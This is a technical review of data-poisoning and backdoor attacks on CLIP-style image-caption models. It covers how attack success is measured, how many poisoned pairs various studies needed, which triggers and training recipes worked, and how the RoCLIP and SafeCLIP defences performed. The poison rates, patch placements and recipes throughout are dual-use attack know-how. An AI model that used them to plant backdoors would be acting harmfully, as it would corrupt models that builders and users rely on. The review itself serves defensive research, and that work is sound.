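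$$(1-p)^{16}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.025^{1/16}\approx 0.21$$

For 2 successes in 16, the upper end of the interval is the success rate at which the probability of two or fewer successes is 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the probability of two or more is 2.5%. The table gives both ends for this case and some others.

| Successes | Reported rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
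|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5 to 100% |
| 0 of 16 | 0% | 0 to 21% |
| 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 2 to 38% |
| 23 of 24 | 95.8% | 79 to 99.9% |
| 16 of 32 | 50% | 32 to 68% |

A defence that cuts successes from 2 in 16 attempts to 0 in 16 may have had no effect. A study with no successes needs at least 72 attempts to bring the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate below 5%.

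The 23 of 24 in the table comes from Yao and colleagues, who reported a rate of 95.83% for their best targeted attack. When they removed each of two components of their method separately, the rates were 87.50% and 83.33%, a difference of one image. They match these rates to the components one way in their text and the other way in their own table. For one defended model they report 64.17%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of images out of 24. It may be a misprint for 54.17%, which is 13 of 24. Printing the counts beside the percentages would have exposed the mistake.

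Even these intervals are too narrow if several attacks share a trained model. A training run that happens to learn rare pairs well makes every attack in it more likely to succeed, so 24 targets in one model provide less information than 24 models with one target each.

### The backdoor z-score

Carlini and Terzis could not afford 32 models for every setting they wanted to study, so they introduced a measure that varies less between runs. The *backdoor z-score* measures how much more similar the embeddings of triggered pictures are to each other than those of ordinary pictures:

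$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\langle f(u\oplus b),f(v\oplus b)\rangle-\operatorname{mean}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{SD}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}$$

The means and the standard deviation are computed over pairs of test images $u$ and $v$. In one model, triggered pairs had a similarity of 0.78 and ordinary pairs had a similarity of 0.1, a gap that Carlini and Terzis describe as five standard deviations.

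The formula in their paper divides by the variance, which is almost certainly a slip for the standard deviation. If a gap of 0.68 is five standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 0.14 and the variance is about 0.018. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, but they report scores between 5 and 6 for their strongest backdoors.

The z-score requires fewer models than the success rate because it has no threshold. A triggered image counts as a success only if the target class scores higher than every other class, so when a backdoor is barely strong enough, a slight difference between two training runs can turn thousands of failures into successes. The same difference changes the similarity between triggered images, and so the z-score, only slightly. Carlini and Terzis used 8 models per setting instead of 32. To justify using the z-score, they showed that the chance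 of two images getting the same label rises exponentially with their similarity.

That argument has a gap, because triggered images can share a label that isn't the attacker's. The z-score does not involve the target class or the text encoder. If the attacker's target were "banana" but the trigger moved every image to the same place in embedding space and the model labeled them all "crossword puzzle", the z-score would be high even though the attack had failed. Any conspicuous patch may also make images somewhat more similar in a clean model, so the z-score, like the success rate, needs a clean baseline.

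The score also has a ceiling, because similarity cannot exceed 1. For the model above, $z$ could not exceed about 6.6. Scores for the largest encoder that Carlini and Terzis tested ranged from 5.1 to 5.9, which leaves little room to distinguish between strong backdoors. Because the standard deviation comes from the model under test, a defence that spreads ordinary images further apart could also lower the score without changing any predicted label.

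Carlini and Terzis use the z-score as a proxy for attack success, and several of their graphs are labeled "attack success rate" in the caption where the discussion gives z-scores. Their findings about patch position, model size and dataset size are based on z-scores, while their headline percentages are based on how often the model predicts the attacker's chosen label.

### When a linear probe disagrees

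Attack success can also be measured with a linear probe. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis found that the probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. For backdoors, they found that the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when the probe was not, and they left the reason as an open question.

A measurement by Bansal and colleagues suggests an explanation. In a poisoned model, triggered images had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to clean photographs of the target class, bananas. The model still labelled them as bananas because training had pulled the trigger directly towards the sentence about bananas, so the triggered images were close to it. A probe doesn't use that sentence. It learns to separate real photographs of bananas from photographs of other things, and a dog photograph with the trigger need not fall on the banana side of that boundary.

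The attack often succeeds against the probe anyway, with a success rate of 89.81% on the undefended model. After the defence by Bansal and colleagues, the rate was 10.46% for zero-shot classification and 3.73% for the probe. A study that tested only the probe would therefore have understated the attack's success against zero-shot users by a factor of nearly three. Conversely, zero-shot results are a poor guide to the risk for the many users who train their own classifier on the embeddings. The probe also provides more correctly classified images on which to test the trigger, since it reached about 40% clean accuracy on the same encoder.

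### Retrieval

CLIP-style models also rank images by how well they match a text query. This use has no class list, and a trigger in the query can affect the ranking. Yao and colleagues measured it with *Hit@k*, which they define as the proportion of target images that rank among the first k results, but they cannot have computed this for their backdoors. Their test set had 25 images per class, so the top ten could contain at most 40% of them, yet they report values of 100%. The figures would make sense if Hit@k were the share of queries that return at least one image of the target class among the first k results.

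The choice of k in Hit@k can hide differences between attacks. With a one-word trigger and models trained on a million pairs from YFCC (a collection of captioned Flickr photographs), optimised captions gave a Hit@1 of 70.62%, compared with 50.47% for randomly chosen captions. At Hit@10 the two were almost level, at 96.05% and 95.09%. A user would therefore notice the difference only when looking at the first result alone.

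A random ranking also scores higher as k grows or the collection shrinks. If 25 of 2,000 images belong to the target class, it has a Hit@1 of 1.3% and a Hit@10 of 12%. If the collection has only 500 images, 25 of them in the target class, these rise to 5% and 40%. Yao and colleagues reported a no-attack baseline of 0.38% for Hit@1 and 5.84% for Hit@10. They gave identical baselines for the CC3M and YFCC models, although the models' clean accuracies were very different, so they may have measured the baseline only once.

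### A minimal reporting protocol

Most of what a reader needs costs no extra training. A study of zero-shot attack success should do at least the following:

1. State the poison count, the poison rate with the dataset it refers to, and the number of epochs.
2. Give the class list and the target, and compute the success rate over images from other classes only.
3. Report clean accuracy and the rate of target labels for a matched clean model and for the poisoned model, each with and without the trigger. If clean accuracy is low, add the success rate among images that the poisoned model otherwise gets right.
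4. Print the evaluation prompts and the source of the poisoned captions, and include one evaluation with prompts that do not occur in the poison.
5. Describe the trigger's size and position, and add it to the full image before resizing if the attacker is an outsider on the web.
6. Report a linear probe beside the zero-shot result. For retrieval, give k, the size of the collection, the number of target images in it and the score without an attack.
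7. Train several models, show the result of each, and give counts and exact intervals for anything that either succeeds or fails.

The last item requires the most compute. A team that can train eight models on CC3M should give each a different random seed and target class, rather than using "banana" as the target for all eight. This design cannot separate the effect of the seed from that of the class, but it tests the attack across variation in both. If the attack worked in all eight models, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate across seeds and classes would be 63% to 100%.

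## How few poisoned pairs are enough, and why do studies disagree?

The two best-known figures in this field both come from Carlini and Terzis, who used three poisoned pairs in 3 million for targeted poisoning and 300 in 3 million, or 0.01%, for a backdoor. The targeted attack worked 40% of the time and the backdoor 50%, though later papers often treat these amounts of poison as sufficient. Two later studies planted a backdoor at about the same rate in the same dataset and reported success rates of 98% and 100%, but neither explains why its result is so much higher.

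### The original experiments

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on CC3M and on a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. For targeted poisoning, they added between 1 and 512 copies of a photograph from CC3M's validation set to the training data, with captions about a randomly chosen ImageNet class. One model can contain several such attacks, so they could use the same 32 models for every poison count.

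With three poisoned pairs in CC3M, the model gave the photograph the intended label, out of a thousand possible ones, in 40% of attempts. With 15 pairs in YFCC, it did so in 20%. The poison rate is 0.0001% in both cases. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison, but they had too few models to tell. If 40% means 13 successes in 32 attempts and 20% means 6 in 32, the exact 95% intervals are 24% to 59% and 7% to 36%. The true rates could be equal, or YFCC could be several times harder to poison even with five times as many planted pairs.

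An attacker who cares about one particular photograph would want a success rate above 40%. Yao and colleagues poisoned CC3M with optimised captions and found that the success rate stopped rising at 35 poisoned captions per image. That is only about 0.001% of the dataset, but more than ten times the widely cited figure.

A backdoor takes more poisoned pairs, because the model has to learn a trigger that works on any image. Carlini and Terzis used a 16-pixel checkerboard patch in a fixed corner. They tested three poisoning rates, and at 0.01% the backdoor had an average success rate of 50%. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

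The lowest of the three rates is almost certainly misprinted with an extra zero. Carlini and Terzis write 0.0005% in their text, which would be 15 pairs in CC3M, but the caption of their graph gives a range from 150 to 1,500 pairs, and 150 pairs are 0.005% of the dataset. Anyone who quotes the rate in the text would therefore make the attack appear to need a tenth as many poisoned pairs as were used.

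They also varied the patch and measured the backdoor z-score instead of the success rate. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor grew stronger as the patch grew from 4 to 16 pixels across. Larger patches brought no significant gain, and at 32 pixels the attack may have weakened. The 16-pixel patch that later studies adopted is therefore close to the best size for the attacker. Placement mattered more than size, since with 75 pairs a patch in a fixed corner gave a z-score of 2.5 and a randomly placed one gave nearly zero.

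Carlini and Terzis contrast their poison rate of 0.01% with the roughly 1% of training data that attacks on supervised models need. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 1% is for clean-label attacks, whereas their attack pairs images with false captions. Clean-label attacks on CLIP-style models have succeeded at 0.05% to 0.07%, so clean-label attacks on supervised models need about 14 to 20 times as much poison, rather than 100 times.

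### Three results at about the same rate

Bansal and colleagues trained three models on CC3M with different numbers of patched images. The attack succeeded 95.26% of the time with 75 poisoned pairs, 98.1% with 300 and 99.94% with 1,500. Huang and colleagues reported a 100% success rate with 0.01% of the pairs poisoned. They write that they reproduced Carlini and Terzis's results except for clean accuracy, but Carlini and Terzis reported a success rate of 50%.

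The table compares the three recipes. The update steps and exposures are calculated from the other figures, assuming CC3M has 3 million pairs. Huang and colleagues had only 2.3 million, so 0.01% of their data is about 230 pairs.

| | Carlini and Terzis | Bansal and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 3 million | 3 million | 2.3 million |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 | 1,024 |
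| Epochs | 30 | 64 | 30 |
| Update steps | 88,000 | 1.5 million | 67,000 |
| Optimiser | momentum SGD | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Poisoned captions | from the training data | prompt templates | prompt templates |
| Target class | random | banana | banana |
| Poisoned pairs | 300 | 75 or 300 | about 230 |
| Exposures | 9,000 | 4,800 or 19,200 | 6,900 |
| Attack success | 50% | 95.3% or 98.1% | 100% |

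The studies disagree most sharply at the smallest count, 75 poisoned pairs. Bansal and colleagues placed their patches at random positions and got 95%. Carlini and Terzis used the same count, patch size and random placement, but found that the model had hardly learned the trigger.

### Explanations that the numbers rule out

The number of times a model sees poisoned pairs may well matter within one recipe, but it does not predict which of these three studies reports the strongest attack. Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 epochs, so their models saw each poisoned pair about twice as often as those of Carlini and Terzis, which might explain the gap at 300 pairs. However, the Bansal model with 75 pairs had only 4,800 exposures, and the one trained by Huang and colleagues had 6,900. Both did far better than the Carlini and Terzis models that reached 50% after 9,000 exposures.

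Researchers disagree about how much extra training helps an attacker. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which introduced the defence RoCLIP, used yet another training setup: a million pairs from CC3M, a batch size of 512 and 24 epochs. It stopped there on the grounds that further training barely improves the model but makes it easier to poison. Yao and colleagues, however, found that their attacks worked after little training. Targeted poisoning reached 50% success by the second epoch, and within two or three epochs their text backdoors ranked an image of the attacker's class first for over 40% of queries.

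The smaller dataset of 2.3 million pairs that Huang and colleagues recovered is unlikely to have helped the attack much. When Carlini and Terzis shrank CC3M but kept 300 poisoned pairs in it, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed.

Carlini and Terzis used the same batch size and number of epochs as Huang and colleagues, so neither setting can explain the difference between 50% and 100%.

Batch size could still help explain the results of Bansal and colleagues. A poisoned pair is one of 128 pairs in their batches and one of 1,024 in the others, so it has more influence on each update that includes it. Their models also received about 17 times as many updates as those of Carlini and Terzis. None of the three studies varied batch size separately, but *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) did so for a different kind of model, which writes short descriptions of program code. At a poison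 rate of 0.1%, the average success rate fell from over 80% with a batch size of 1 to under 5% with a batch size of 32.

That result supports the general idea but is weak evidence about CLIP. The batches were much smaller than any used for CLIP-style models. The models also made fewer updates with larger batches, and one of them, PLBART, wrote poor summaries at a batch size of 32, so some of the drop may reflect undertraining. In a contrastive loss, batch size also determines how many wrong captions the model must distinguish from the right one for each image, a role it doesn't have in training a code summariser.

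Luck is a possible explanation for the disagreement, but not a good one. The 50% is an average over 32 models, and Carlini and Terzis do not report results for individual models. Perhaps half of them learned the backdoor almost perfectly and the rest hardly at all. If so, a study that trained a single model would have an even chance of reporting something close to 100%. But Bansal and colleagues had two high results at 0.01% or below, and Huang and colleagues had three, because they repeated the patch attack on CC12M (100%) and on RedCaps, a set of captioned Reddit images (96.9%). The chance of five such results in a row would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

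### Explanations nobody has tested

Unlike Carlini and Terzis, both studies with high success rates used AdamW, captioned the poisoned images with prompt templates, and chose "banana" as the target. Any of these differences could explain the higher success rates, but the published results are not enough to separate their effects.

The optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into changes to the model's weights. Momentum SGD moves every weight in proportion to a running average of its gradients. AdamW also divides each step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight that receives only small gradients can still move a long way. This may plausibly help a model learn from a few hundred unusual pairs, but that is conjecture. Because of the same division, the learning rates in the table are not comparable between the two optimisers.

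A backdoor attack has two steps. The image encoder must learn to place triggered images close together, and they must then be closer to the target class's prompt than to any of the other 999. The captions and the target class affect the second step. Carlini and Terzis have evidence that the first step worked in at least one of their models, where a poison rate of 0.01% raised the similarity between pairs of triggered images to five standard deviations above normal. If the same was true of their other models, many of the failed attacks failed at the second step. In those cases, the encoder would have learned the trigger but placed the triggered images nearest to the wrong class.

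This is to be expected given their choice of captions and targets. They collected captions by searching the training data for the class name, and some of the matches are misleading. One caption for "basketball" describes a hoop on the side of a rural house. They also seem to have chosen the class at random, as they did for targeted poisoning, so some targets were probably rare in CC3M and their prompts poorly placed in the embedding space. By contrast, "banana" is a common word in CC3M, and a poisoned caption built from a prompt template pulls triggered images directly towards the sentences used in the evaluation.

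This account fits the gap at 300 pairs better than the one at 75. With 75 randomly placed patches, Carlini and Terzis got a z-score near zero. The z-score does not involve the target class or its prompt, so their models had failed at the first step. The training recipe is the more likely cause of the gap at 75 pairs, through the optimiser, the batch size or the far greater number of updates. The captions could also have contributed, because templated captions about bananas resemble each other more than web captions do, and so move the embeddings of patched images in a more consistent direction.

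Using the same recipe does not guarantee the same result either.

A small experiment could settle much of this. A team could start from the recipe of Huang and colleagues at a rate of 0.01% and change one thing at a time by using captions from the training data, random target classes, or momentum SGD. Training eight models for each of these three variants and eight for the original recipe would take about 3,200 GPU-hours, less than half of the 6,700 that Huang and colleagues estimate for repeating their whole study.

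### Other triggers and other encoders

The claim that 0.01% is enough holds for a patch backdoor on a ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues also tested eight other backdoor attacks and a second image encoder, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each attack, they searched a coarse grid of poison rates for the lowest one that gave a high success rate. They settled on 0.01% only for the patch on the ResNet-50.

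The table gives the success rates on CC3M without any defence.

| Trigger | Poison rate | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% (ResNet-50), 0.1% (ViT-B/16) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Blend (a faint cartoon over the image) | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| SIG (a periodic pattern) | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |
| Nashville (a photo filter) | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
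| WaNet (a slight warping) | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| BLTO (a pattern from an image generator) | 0.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 79.5% | 28.5% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 36.2% |

The transformer received ten times as much poison as the other encoder, so similar results on the two don't show that the patch is equally strong on both. Huang and colleagues do not report results for the transformer at 0.01%. Since they were looking for the lowest workable rate, the attack was presumably much weaker there. They tested only widely spaced rates, so the minimum for the transformer could lie anywhere between 0.01% and the rate they used.

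At equal poison rates, the transformer resisted most of the attacks better, especially WaNet and the clean-label patch. But Blend and SIG, which both cover the whole image, worked better on the transformer. The BLTO result is unreliable because that transformer classified only 6.4% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 15% for the others, so it had probably trained badly. Each combination had only one model, so a repeat could change any of these numbers.

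The training data also matters. With the ResNet-50 and the same 0.1% rate, WaNet succeeded 92.3% of the time on CC12M but only 35.8% on RedCaps, while SIG did much better on RedCaps (97.9%) than on CC12M (61.7%). Only the patch was consistently strong across all three datasets.

These results also complicate the comparison with Bansal and colleagues, who poisoned 1,500 pairs, a rate of 0.05%, and got 99.45% with a blended trigger and 99.17% with WaNet on a ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues had the stronger patch attack, but they got only 75.9% and 83.8% with these subtler triggers, at twice the poison rate. Part of the reason is that triggers with the same name can differ. One team blended in random noise and the other a picture of Hello Kitty. Bansal and colleagues also trained for longer, which may have given their models more time to learn a faint signal, but neither team tested this.

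An outsider who buys expired domains would pay far more to poison 0.1% of a dataset than 0.01%, because the price rises much faster than the share poisoned. To estimate the cost of an attack, a defender first has to specify the trigger and the encoder.

### Poisoning a model that is already trained

Some of the smallest poison counts come from experiments that start with OpenAI's released CLIP and poison only its fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues did this with three attacks on image search.

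The first attack links descriptions of one class to a single picture, for instance all texts about sheep to one photograph of an aeroplane. The second links them to a whole class of pictures, including ones the model has never seen. The third plants two such links at once. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 model for 10 epochs on each of two datasets, Flickr-PASCAL (about 160,000 pairs) and COCO (about 600,000). They poisoned 125 pairs in Flickr-PASCAL and 1,420 in COCO, and doubled those numbers for the third attack.

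On Flickr-PASCAL, the single aeroplane appeared among the first ten results for 96.8% of the sheep texts, compared with a baseline of 3.2%. In the other attack, where any aeroplane counted, the figure rose from a baseline of 20.0% to 93.6%. On COCO, where the researchers linked boats to dogs, both attacks were weaker (78.4% and 51.6%) despite a poison rate three times as high. When the researchers planted two links at once, both worked, but not equally well. On Flickr-PASCAL, the link from sheep to aeroplanes reached 97.6% and one from sofas to birds only 55.2%.

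Yang and colleagues tried every combination of the 20 classes in PASCAL, whereas most studies test only a convenient pair. Most attacks succeeded, typically bringing the first picture of the target class to around tenth place or better. The exception was "person" as the target. Many pictures filed under other classes also show people, such as a chair with a family sitting on it, so the model kept learning the correct association from them. The attack also carried over to new data. On the PASCAL test pictures, a model poisoned through Visual Genome, a different set of captioned images, showed aeroplanes when asked for sheep about as often as one poisoned through Flickr-PASCAL.

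These experiments show that a few hundred poisoned pairs can redirect a well-trained model. They are weak evidence about pretraining, because their poison rates are shares of a small fine-tuning set. The table gives each poison count as a share of the fine-tuning set and of the 400 million pairs on which OpenAI trained the original model. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), a study of how to remove backdoors, uses 1,500 poisoned pairs in 500,000, as Bansal and colleagues did two years earlier.

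| Experiment | Poisoned pairs | Share of fine-tuning set | Share of 400 million | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Flickr-PASCAL | 125 | 0.08% | 0.00003% | 1,250 |
| Yang and colleagues, COCO | 1,420 | 0.24% | 0.0004% | 14,200 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,500 | 0.3% | 0.0004% | 7,500 |
| *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* | 1,500 | 0.3% | 0.0004% | 15,000 |

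In the last two rows, the model was poisoned at a rate of 0.3%. The 0.0004% figure is the same 1,500 poisoned pairs as a share of the original 400 million. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* uses batches of 128 pairs, so about one batch in three contains a poisoned pair, which makes up almost 1% of that batch. If an outsider had instead slipped the 1,500 pairs into the original 400 million, about one in eight of OpenAI's batches of 32,768 would contain a poisoned pair, alongside more than 32,000 clean ones. To match the 0.3% rate, the outsider would need 1.2 million poisoned pairs.

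The model also sees clean pairs about bananas and dogs both before and after each poisoned pair in pretraining, whereas in these fine-tuning experiments the poison comes at the very end. The researchers then test the model before further clean training can weaken the poison's effect.

Yang and colleagues have some evidence that the poison rate should be measured against the fine-tuning set. They cut COCO to a half and then a quarter of its size while keeping the rate at 0.24%, which reduced the poison from 1,420 pairs to about 355. Attack strength showed no relation to dataset size. This could mean that the rate decided the outcome, or that 355 pairs were already plenty. Keeping the count at 355 while adding clean data would have distinguished the two explanations.

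The rate within the fine-tuning set matters to a company that adapts a public model to, say, product photographs scraped from online shops. An outsider could plausibly supply 0.3% of such a small scrape, but that doesn't show what the same outsider could do to the original pretraining run. The lowest rate at which Carlini and Terzis tested a backdoor in pretraining was 0.0025%, more than six times the 0.0004% in the table, and even at that rate the trigger worked only when the patch stayed in one corner. The misprinted 0.0005% in their paper makes the gap look much smaller than it is.

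## Can a model be trained safely on data that contains poison?

A team that scrapes hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs has to assume that attackers planted some of them. It can try to find and delete those pairs, or it can change the training procedure so that the model does not learn the attacker's association from them. The two best-known defences of the second kind, RoCLIP (2023) and SafeCLIP (2024), come from the same researchers, Wenhan Yang, Jingdong Gao and Baharan Mirzasoleiman. (The Yang who poisoned fine-tuning data in the experiments described earlier is someone else.)

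### RoCLIP: swapping the captions

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* describes a procedure that trains on the real captions in most epochs and on substitutes in the rest. RoCLIP keeps a pool of caption embeddings, 2% as many as there are pairs in the dataset, or 20,000 for a million pairs. The pool is a queue: after each batch, that batch's captions join at the end and the oldest ones drop out. In every K-th epoch, RoCLIP ignores the caption that came with an image and uses the most similar caption in the pool instead. If $P$ is the pool, the substitute for the caption of image $j$ is

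$$T'_j=\underset{p\in P}{\arg\max}\ \langle I_j,p\rangle$$

and training uses the usual contrastive loss with $T'_j$ in place of $T_j$. In every epoch, RoCLIP also crops, flips, recolours or blurs the images at random, and replaces, swaps or deletes words in the captions. The researchers call these changes augmentations.

RoCLIP will usually match an ordinary dog photo to another caption about dogs in the pool, so the swap does little harm. If a patched dog photo has the planted caption "a ripe banana", RoCLIP should also swap that for a caption about dogs, as long as the photo's embedding is still near those of other dog photos. Training then pulls the embedding back towards dogs and undoes some of what the model learned in the ordinary epochs. In one test, the researchers planted 15 copies of a deer photo with captions about trucks. RoCLIP matched most clean images to captions of the right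 category, and matched the deer to captions that were not about trucks.

The defence therefore works only if poisoned images stay near their true category early in training. The researchers expect this because thousands of dog photos with dog captions push the encoders in roughly the same direction, so the similarity of clean pairs should rise quickly. A dog photo with a banana caption pushes against them, so its similarity should rise more slowly.

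### What RoCLIP achieved

For the main experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 model on a million pairs from CC3M with K = 3. They planted 50 captions for each of 16 target images and added a backdoor patch to another 150 images, using one randomly chosen target class. Each row of the table describes one trained model.

| | Targeted images misclassified | Triggered images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
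| No defence | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 234 of 300 (78%) |
| RoCLIP, K = 3 | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |

The fall from 15 successes to 2 is too large to be explained by the choice of images, but 2 out of 16 is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 38%. The backdoor result is more precise for this model, with an upper limit of about 1.2% on the success rate, but it is weak evidence about other target classes or another training run.

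The researchers label the targeted attack 0.005%, or 50 captions in a million, but that rate is for one target. All 16 targets together account for 800 planted pairs, or 0.08% of the dataset.

RoCLIP lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 9.6% to 6.6%, although the average over ten test datasets fell by only about one percentage point. Linear probes improved on most datasets, for example from 70.5% to 79.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. But the undefended model was trained without augmentations, which improve linear probes even without an attack.

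A smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs separates the two parts of the defence.

| | Targeted success | Backdoor success | CIFAR-10 linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Augmentations only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Augmentations alone removed nearly all of the backdoor and gave the most accurate model. One likely reason is that random crops often cut off the corner, where the researchers put the patch. The pool may add protection against targeted poisoning, but if this experiment also used 16 targets, the difference between 12.5% and 0% is two images. Anyone testing a defence that includes augmentations should compare it with augmentations alone.

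The researchers swapped captions every second epoch (K = 2) to defend against heavier poisoning. No targeted attack succeeded at poison rates of 0.1% or 0.5%, but 12.5% of attacks succeeded at 1%. Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 21.3%. The accuracy figures are identical at every poison rate, so the researchers probably measured them once. The poison rate is ambiguous. At 1%, one target has 10,000 planted captions, and if all 16 targets had that many, poison would make up 16% of the dataset.

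### SafeCLIP: withholding the captions

RoCLIP still trains on the planted pairs in most or half of the epochs. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, argue that a single pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough for an attack to succeed, so a defence has to keep those pairs away from the contrastive loss from the beginning. SafeCLIP does this in four steps:

1. For five epochs, it trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone. Each encoder learns to give similar embeddings to similar inputs, without any information about which caption belongs to which image. To prevent copies of one poisoned image from clustering together, SafeCLIP compares each item with its nearest neighbour in a random pool instead of only with an altered version of itself.
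2. It makes one pass over all the pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This links large groups, such as dog photos and dog captions, but should barely affect a rare mismatch.
3. It sorts the pairs into a safe set and a risky set by the similarity between image and caption.
4. It trains on the safe pairs with the contrastive loss and on the risky ones with the separate image and text losses. After each epoch it sorts the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

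The sorting in step 3 uses a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the similarities as a blend of two bell curves. If the higher curve has mean $\mu_1$, standard deviation $\sigma_1$ and weight $\pi_1$, and the lower one has $\mu_0$, $\sigma_0$ and $\pi_0$, then a pair with similarity $s$ belongs to the higher curve with probability

$$p(s)=\frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\pi_0\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)+\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}$$

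where $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density. SafeCLIP puts the pair in the safe set if this probability exceeds 0.9. That is strict enough to exclude most clean data at first. The safe set started with 17.8% of CC3M and 11.4% of a million-pair subset. Growing by one percentage point per epoch, it would contain about 60% of CC3M at the end of a 48-epoch run, so the model would never learn from the captions of the other 40%.

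The researchers reported a poison rate of 0.05% in the million-pair subset before sorting and 0.000375% in the safe set. The second figure is hard to interpret because it amounts to less than half a pair in a safe set of about 114,000, so it must be an average over several attacks or use a different denominator. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 had a clearer effect, making the safe set four times as large and raising its reported poison rate 17-fold.

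### SafeCLIP's results

The table shows attack success rates without a defence and with SafeCLIP. The poison rate was 0.05% for the targeted and patch attacks and 0.15% for the others. CC1M is one million pairs chosen at random from CC3M.

| Dataset | Pairs | Targeted | Patch | Clean-label patch | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3 million | 93.75% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 58.3% → 0% | 100% → 0.3% | 96% → 0% |
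| CC1M | 1 million | 93.75% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 71.0% → 0% | 99.3% → 0% | 96.3% → 0% |
| COCO | 80,000 | 62.5% → 0% | 31.0% → 0% | 71.6% → 0% | 95.3% → 2% | 7.6% → 0% |
| Visual Genome | about 108,000 | 62.5% → 0% | 1.3% → 0% | 28.6% → 0% | 90.3% → 5% | 18.6% → 0% |

The researchers report that Visual Genome has 10,877 images, which is almost certainly a misprint for 108,077, since 5.4 million descriptions would otherwise mean about 500 per image. They used one caption per image from both COCO and Visual Genome.

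Each targeted result again rests on 16 images, so a rate of 0% on one dataset is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%. Pooling all four datasets gives 0 successes in 64 attempts, which lowers the upper limit to about 6% if we treat attempts that share a model as independent. Some of the zeros, such as the one for the patch on Visual Genome, are uninformative because the attack hardly worked to begin with.

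The amount of targeted poison is unclear here too. A rate of 0.05% on COCO is 40 planted pairs. If that is the total for all 16 targets, each had two or three pairs. If each target had 40, the overall rate was 0.8%, and SafeCLIP withstood 16 times as much poison.

On CC3M, SafeCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 18.2%, compared with 19.4% for the undefended model, but its average over ten datasets was slightly higher than the undefended model's. RoCLIP with K = 2 also blocked every attack on CC3M, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 5.8%. Part of that gap may come from training time, because the researchers trained RoCLIP for only its recommended 24 epochs and the other models for 48.

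SafeCLIP is less effective at higher poison rates. With 0.1% of CC1M poisoned, one of the 16 targeted attacks succeeded. At 0.5%, the researchers write, the warm-up could no longer separate most of the poison from the clean data. They suggest that a small set of trusted pairs would help. They tested SafeCLIP against poisoned images, while Yao and colleagues later tested both RoCLIP and SafeCLIP against poisoned text.

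### Do poisoned pairs really align more slowly?

Both defences rely on poisoned pairs having low similarity when the defence first compares images with captions. RoCLIP assumes this holds during ordinary training, at least early on. SafeCLIP found that ordinary training closes the similarity gap between poisoned and clean pairs within one epoch at a poison rate of 0.01%, so it uses its warm-up to create the gap.

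The appendix to the RoCLIP paper contains a more detailed test. After one epoch of training on a million pairs, the researchers looked for similarity thresholds that would exclude 75% and 95% of the poisoned pairs, and counted how many clean pairs fell below each.

| Poison rate | Clean pairs below the threshold that excludes 75% of the poison | Clean pairs below the threshold that excludes 95% of the poison |
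|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 99.55% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 97.1% |

If poisoned and clean pairs had the same distribution of similarities, 75% of the clean pairs would fall below the first threshold and 95% below the second. At a poison rate of 0.005%, the shares are much lower, so poisoned pairs are less similar than clean ones. At 0.01%, they are only slightly less similar, and at 0.1% and above, they are more similar. At 0.1%, a quarter of the poisoned pairs lie above the first threshold, compared with only 1.7% of the clean pairs.

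The researchers used these figures to argue that filtering by similarity throws away too much clean data. The figures are also evidence against RoCLIP's own premise when the poison rate is much above 0.01%.

Bansal and colleagues saw the same reversal with backdoors. In a model trained on CC3M with 300 poisoned pairs (0.01%), the similarity of the poisoned pairs rose much faster than that of the clean ones, for both a patch and a blended trigger. In another run, with 1,000 blended-trigger pairs among 1.5 million, 368 of the 5,000 pairs with the highest similarity after eight epochs were poisoned, about 110 times the rate in the whole dataset.

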